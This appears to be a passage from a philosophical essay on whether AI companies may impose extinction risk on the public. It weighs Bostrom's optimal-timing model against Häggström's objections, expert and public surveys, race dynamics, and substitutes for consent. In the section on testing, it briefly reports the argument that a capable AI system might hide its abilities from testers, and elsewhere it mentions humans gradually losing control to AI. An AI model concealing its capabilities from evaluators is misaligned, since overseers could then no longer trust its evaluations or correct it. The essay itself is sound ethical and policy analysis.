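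Nobody can check these figures, which are closer to personal guesses than to an engineer's estimate of deaths from a chemical plant. But anyone who believes the lower figure thinks everyone alive faces a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, and almost none of them have agreed to it. The companies' defenders reply that the benefits would be enormous, that people are dying while the world waits for those benefits, and that rivals would go ahead anyway.

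### The case for building it soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to persuade people that AI could cause extinction, and he has now argued carefully for accepting a good deal of that risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them, and might also help prevent wars and engineered plagues.

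In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the chance of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any x below about 97%.

The cut-offs in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend on how long people would live after a success and how much better their lives would be:

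| Life expectancy after a success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Call the risk of launching today p₀, the rate at which research reduces it r, and the annual death rates before and after a successful launch m₀ and m₁. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

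t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

At that point, the extra deaths from waiting any longer would cancel out the gain in safety. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. When research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's results include these:

| Risk if launched today | Best wait | Best wait if people discount future years by 3% a year |
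|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

His more elaborate models allow for faster safety research once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers could then study the actual system. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Bostrom sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that in these models it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

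Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. It also leaves out future generations. In a 2003 paper, he showed that counting them can justify very long delays if the delays make extinction less likely. So people who want to maximise total benefits could draw opposite conclusions from his work, depending on whether they count people who have not been born.

### How many people die during a delay

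The reply that delay also imposes risk depends on how many people would die during the delay, and Bostrom's formula exaggerates that number. It converts a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year among 8 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The formula gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts too many deaths early, since most people now alive are still young or middle-aged.

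This correction makes a large difference to short delays. Suppose the risk today is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With a death rate of 0.8% in Bostrom's formula, the best wait is about eleven years instead of eight months, and people would launch at a risk of around 6% instead of 19%. The correction does not require anyone to value long lives less than Bostrom does.

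A lower risk does not justify every delay. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. About 8% of people now alive would die during those years, so roughly 91.5% would live to benefit from a successful launch, compared with 95% if the launch happened today. On a simple count of existing people, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

The count does not show the conflict between people of different ages. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so waiting raises her chance of surviving to benefit from 95% to about 98.5%. For an 80-year-old, who is more likely than not to die in that time, waiting cuts it from 95% to less than 50%. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are comfortable and secure. He adds that giving extra weight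 to the worst off would generally favour launching sooner.

Contractualists may find this awkward. If they compare each person's prospects, the 80-year-old man has a much stronger complaint against the delay than the 25-year-old woman has against an immediate launch, because he loses about half his chance of a very long life and she loses a few percentage points of hers.

The 25-year-old can reply that the old man is asking to be rescued, while she is asking other people not to kill her. The patients who need the plant's medicine and the residents who breathe its emissions differ in the same way. She can add that his rescue is speculative, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would cure ageing, or how soon. But a government that bans the technology does something to the old man too, because it stops others from trying to save him. A defender of delay must therefore justify it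 to him, and cannot assume that waiting does no harm.

### Eight billion people on one operating table

Bostrom's heart patient chooses to risk her own life in the hope of prolonging it. Treating humanity as the patient looks like the step Keating objected to when he wrote that populations are not persons writ large.

That objection is weaker than usual here because the risk is one of common fate. As with the plant's storage tank, no one would die for someone else's gain. But this holds only if the new medicine reaches everyone, which is a large assumption about a technology that a few companies own.

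The calculation gives the same result whether or not the assumption holds. Bostrom notes that the chance of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and let the other four live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would pass the test. If nobody knew beforehand who would survive, the launch would also raise the life expectancy of everyone who now has less than 56 years left to live, though not of most children. Few people would think this made the launch permissible, and the official who refuses to add up lives can readily explain why.

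### Longer lives and other ends

How much a 1,400-year life is worth depends on a person's conception of the good. Risk attitude matters less than one might expect. Someone who valued every year equally would accept up to an 83% chance of death for such a life, even with Buchak's squared risk function, which gives extra weight to the worst outcome.

Many people do not value years that way. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, and accepts that this view would justify much longer delays. He rejects it because the later years seem unattractive mainly when people are ill and lonely, and a superintelligence might restore their health. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that many very old people want to go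 on living, but not that they would gamble everyone's life to live another thousand years.

A person who loves life at 80 can also care about things that do not depend on her own survival. She may want her grandchildren to grow up, her language to continue or her religious community to outlive her. Extinction would prevent all of these, while her own death at 85 may not prevent any. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, because people love their grandparents as well as their grandchildren. But his calculation leaves out the concern that living people may have for people who do not exist yet.

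Some people might also not welcome the world that follows a successful launch. Häggström expects that even a success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform all of society. Someone who hates her job might find that liberating, but a carpenter who is proud of being needed, or a family that wants its children to live much as their ancestors did, could count it as a serious loss. An analyst who multiplies years of life by their quality could in principle account for these judgements, but would need a different quality figure for each person, and for some people that figure would be lower after a success than it is today.

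In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects to focusing on people's well-being instead of their preferences. He thinks the average person would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He calls it paternalism to answer that such people misunderstand their own interests, and he is right that this paternalism needs a justification. Doctors who think an operation would help a competent patient still have to let her refuse it.

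Keating's ranking of interests partly supports the developers' case. Dementia and cancer are grave harms whatever a person values, so preventing them is an urgent reason to develop new medicine. Living far beyond a normal human lifespan looks more like a benefit, which some people want badly and others do not want at all. But most of the value in Bostrom's calculation comes from those extra centuries. If success added only 20 years of life at today's quality, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 33%.

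### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström opens his argument with the example of a passenger travelling by taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström then compares the driver with Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. He admits that a useful AI product is worth far more than five minutes. But the possible loss is also far greater, nobody can reliably estimate its probability, and the driver at least asks his passengers. GPT-5 came out that month and did not destroy the world. As with the collider, that outcome was likely even if the release carried a real risk.

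Some level of risk must be acceptable, because even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

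A Faust parameter describes the bargain that one person would accept, and Faust pledged only his own soul. If Aaronson's 2% were applied to everyone, he would be accepting 160 million expected deaths, mostly among people who would accept less risk than he would. Häggström does not base his case on expected deaths, because philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. The risk can be compared with ordinary safety rules without that calculation. A 2% chance of extinction spread evenly over the rest of this century is about 1 in 3,700 a year for each person, nearly three times the British regulator's normal limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

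The risk also accumulates. If each new system has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the total risk passes 50% after 35 releases, and several companies release new systems every year. Keeping the total risk for all 35 below 2% would mean limiting each to about 1 in 1,700.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), finds the same difficulty in the rule that people should avoid actions that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Each release may add too little danger to trigger the rule, even though all the releases together would. She points out that the rule does not specify how many decisions to consider at once. A company has an interest in considering its releases one at a time, but the people exposed face the combined risk. That seems a good reason to set one limit for the whole series.

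Testing may not show whether a company has kept to such a limit. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a sufficiently capable system might hide its abilities from the testers. Bostrom is more hopeful about testing, but the tests he assumes in his model usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they would be of little use for enforcing a limit of 2%.

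### What experts expect and what the public would accept

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk, a broader set of dangers than extinction. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. For five risks, the average estimate stayed above 10% even if people adopted practical safeguards.

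The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Both thresholds are far short of extinction, so 21.5% can't be used as the chance of extinction in Bostrom's formula. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

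The experts thought AI users and the general public were the most exposed to harm, while AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because others bear the consequences. Peter Slattery, who helped run the study, told the University of Queensland (2026) that the public has little power to reduce these harms, and that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down.

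The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

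If Bostrom is right about the benefits, the ten-year delay would cause more deaths among people alive today than it would prevent. Most respondents therefore either doubt those benefits or care about something besides how many of those people survive. A young respondent might also support the delay purely for her own sake.

Refusing a 1% risk is even further from Bostrom's results, since he calculates that 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33%. Caution alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because to refuse, someone who cared only about her own years of life would have to treat a 1% chance of death as though it were 33%. People who refuse may be thinking of their children or of everyone else who would die, or they may not believe the offer. A short survey question cannot separate these reasons.

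Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as flying. This comparison requires treating a small chance of an enormous catastrophe as a steady toll of deaths, which he likens to five airliners crashing every day. Someone who thinks risks in which everyone shares the same fate differ morally from independent ones need not accept it. The survey's other answers do not depend on the comparison, and they make it hard for a developer to claim the public would have agreed if asked.

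### "Someone else will build it"

Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". If so, a company that stops building leaves the work to another, and the public is no safer.

This can sometimes be a good justification. Suppose a reckless company will certainly launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a careful company can launch first with a system that has an 8% chance. The careful company can truthfully tell each person on Earth that its launch improves her prospects. Both an analyst who adds up benefits and an ex ante contractualist would approve.

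But the careful company has to be right about how its rival will respond. If its entry makes both companies hurry and raises the risk to 12%, everyone is worse off. Häggström's short history of the industry suggests this is a real danger. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the good of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say it would be more responsible than the last, and the four ended up racing each other.

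Winning the race to AGI doesn't end the danger either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there are several independent catastrophic risks. Even if the winner's AI pursued the goals its makers intended, people could misuse it, or humans could gradually lose control to such systems. Some of these disasters might happen long after the race, and racing makes them more likely because it puts speed ahead of precautions.

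Developers may keep racing to build dangerous AI even though a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. In the economic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would strike all the competitors equally, yet increasing the risk does not stop them racing. This can happen when a developer is sure that her rival will launch an equally dangerous system. She faces the same chance of death whether or not she competes, so only the prize affects her choice. Competing may be rational for her, but people outside the race face the same danger without a chance at the prize.

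Each company can excuse itself by saying that it would gladly stop if the others did, but when every company says this, the public remains in danger from all of them. Rawls described reasonable people as ready to propose fair terms and to keep them if others do. A company that blames its rivals is claiming that it would keep such terms, so the public can fairly ask it to propose them too. It would have to say publicly which limits it would accept, what evidence of its rivals' compliance it would need, and that it supports laws binding every company. If it lobbies against such laws, its rivals are probably not its real reason for continuing.

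Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could push the work into secret military programmes or to less scrupulous countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous leap in AI when it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a dangerously powerful authority. He prefers that a leading company use its lead to take extra precautions, but notes that present leads are a few months. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance. The dangers of a pause are good reasons to design limits carefully, and the people exposed to the risks of AI would want someone to consider them, but they don't excuse a company that has never tried to negotiate limits.

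### What could stand in for consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and suggests that developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not insist on giving everyone on Earth a veto, which would amount to a ban. In his earlier paper, he called for democratic elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

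A world vote would have one advantage over the vote on the chemical plant, since the winning side would share the danger. But no institution could hold one. Nearly a third of the world's people are under 18 and could not vote, though they have the most years to lose. The old could also outvote the young, or the reverse, on a question where their interests conflict.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which comes close to Häggström's demand. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Most safety proposals ask only for precautions, but this one makes public permission a condition of going ahead. The statement does not specify how strong the support must be or whose support counts. Its signatures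 are no substitute for a vote, though the signatories need less authority to object to a risk than a company needs to impose one.

The companies' own safety policies are a much weaker substitute. Häggström describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company tests its systems for dangerous abilities, rates the risk from low to critical, and limits what it may do at each level. Such a policy may well prevent harm, but OpenAI chose the levels, runs the tests, and revised the framework in 2025. The public can't enforce the policy or veto a change to it.

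Binding laws give the public more control, because legislators can punish a company that breaks them and voters can replace the legislators. Noetel points to the European Union's 2024 legislation on AI and to California's rules for the most advanced systems. He also reports that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting. People who trust a product may choose to use it and accept some risk to themselves, but their choice doesn't give the company permission to endanger people who don't use it.

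Some philosophers think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. Vredenburgh considers a regulator who believes this and deliberately enforces safety rules weakly, hoping for a disaster that will change people's minds. She argues that the regulator would be using the victims merely as a means of protecting others. The plan would also need an accident bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to threaten humanity, and no regulator could arrange that.

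Slattery thinks laws and treaties may become necessary because no company or government has enough reason to slow down alone. A treaty would also represent more of the people at risk. The European Union and California together contain about 6% of the world's population, so their legislators can restrain companies for everyone's benefit but cannot consent to the risk on behalf of the other 94%. Governments that signed a treaty could claim to speak for many more people, although some of them do not hold free elections.
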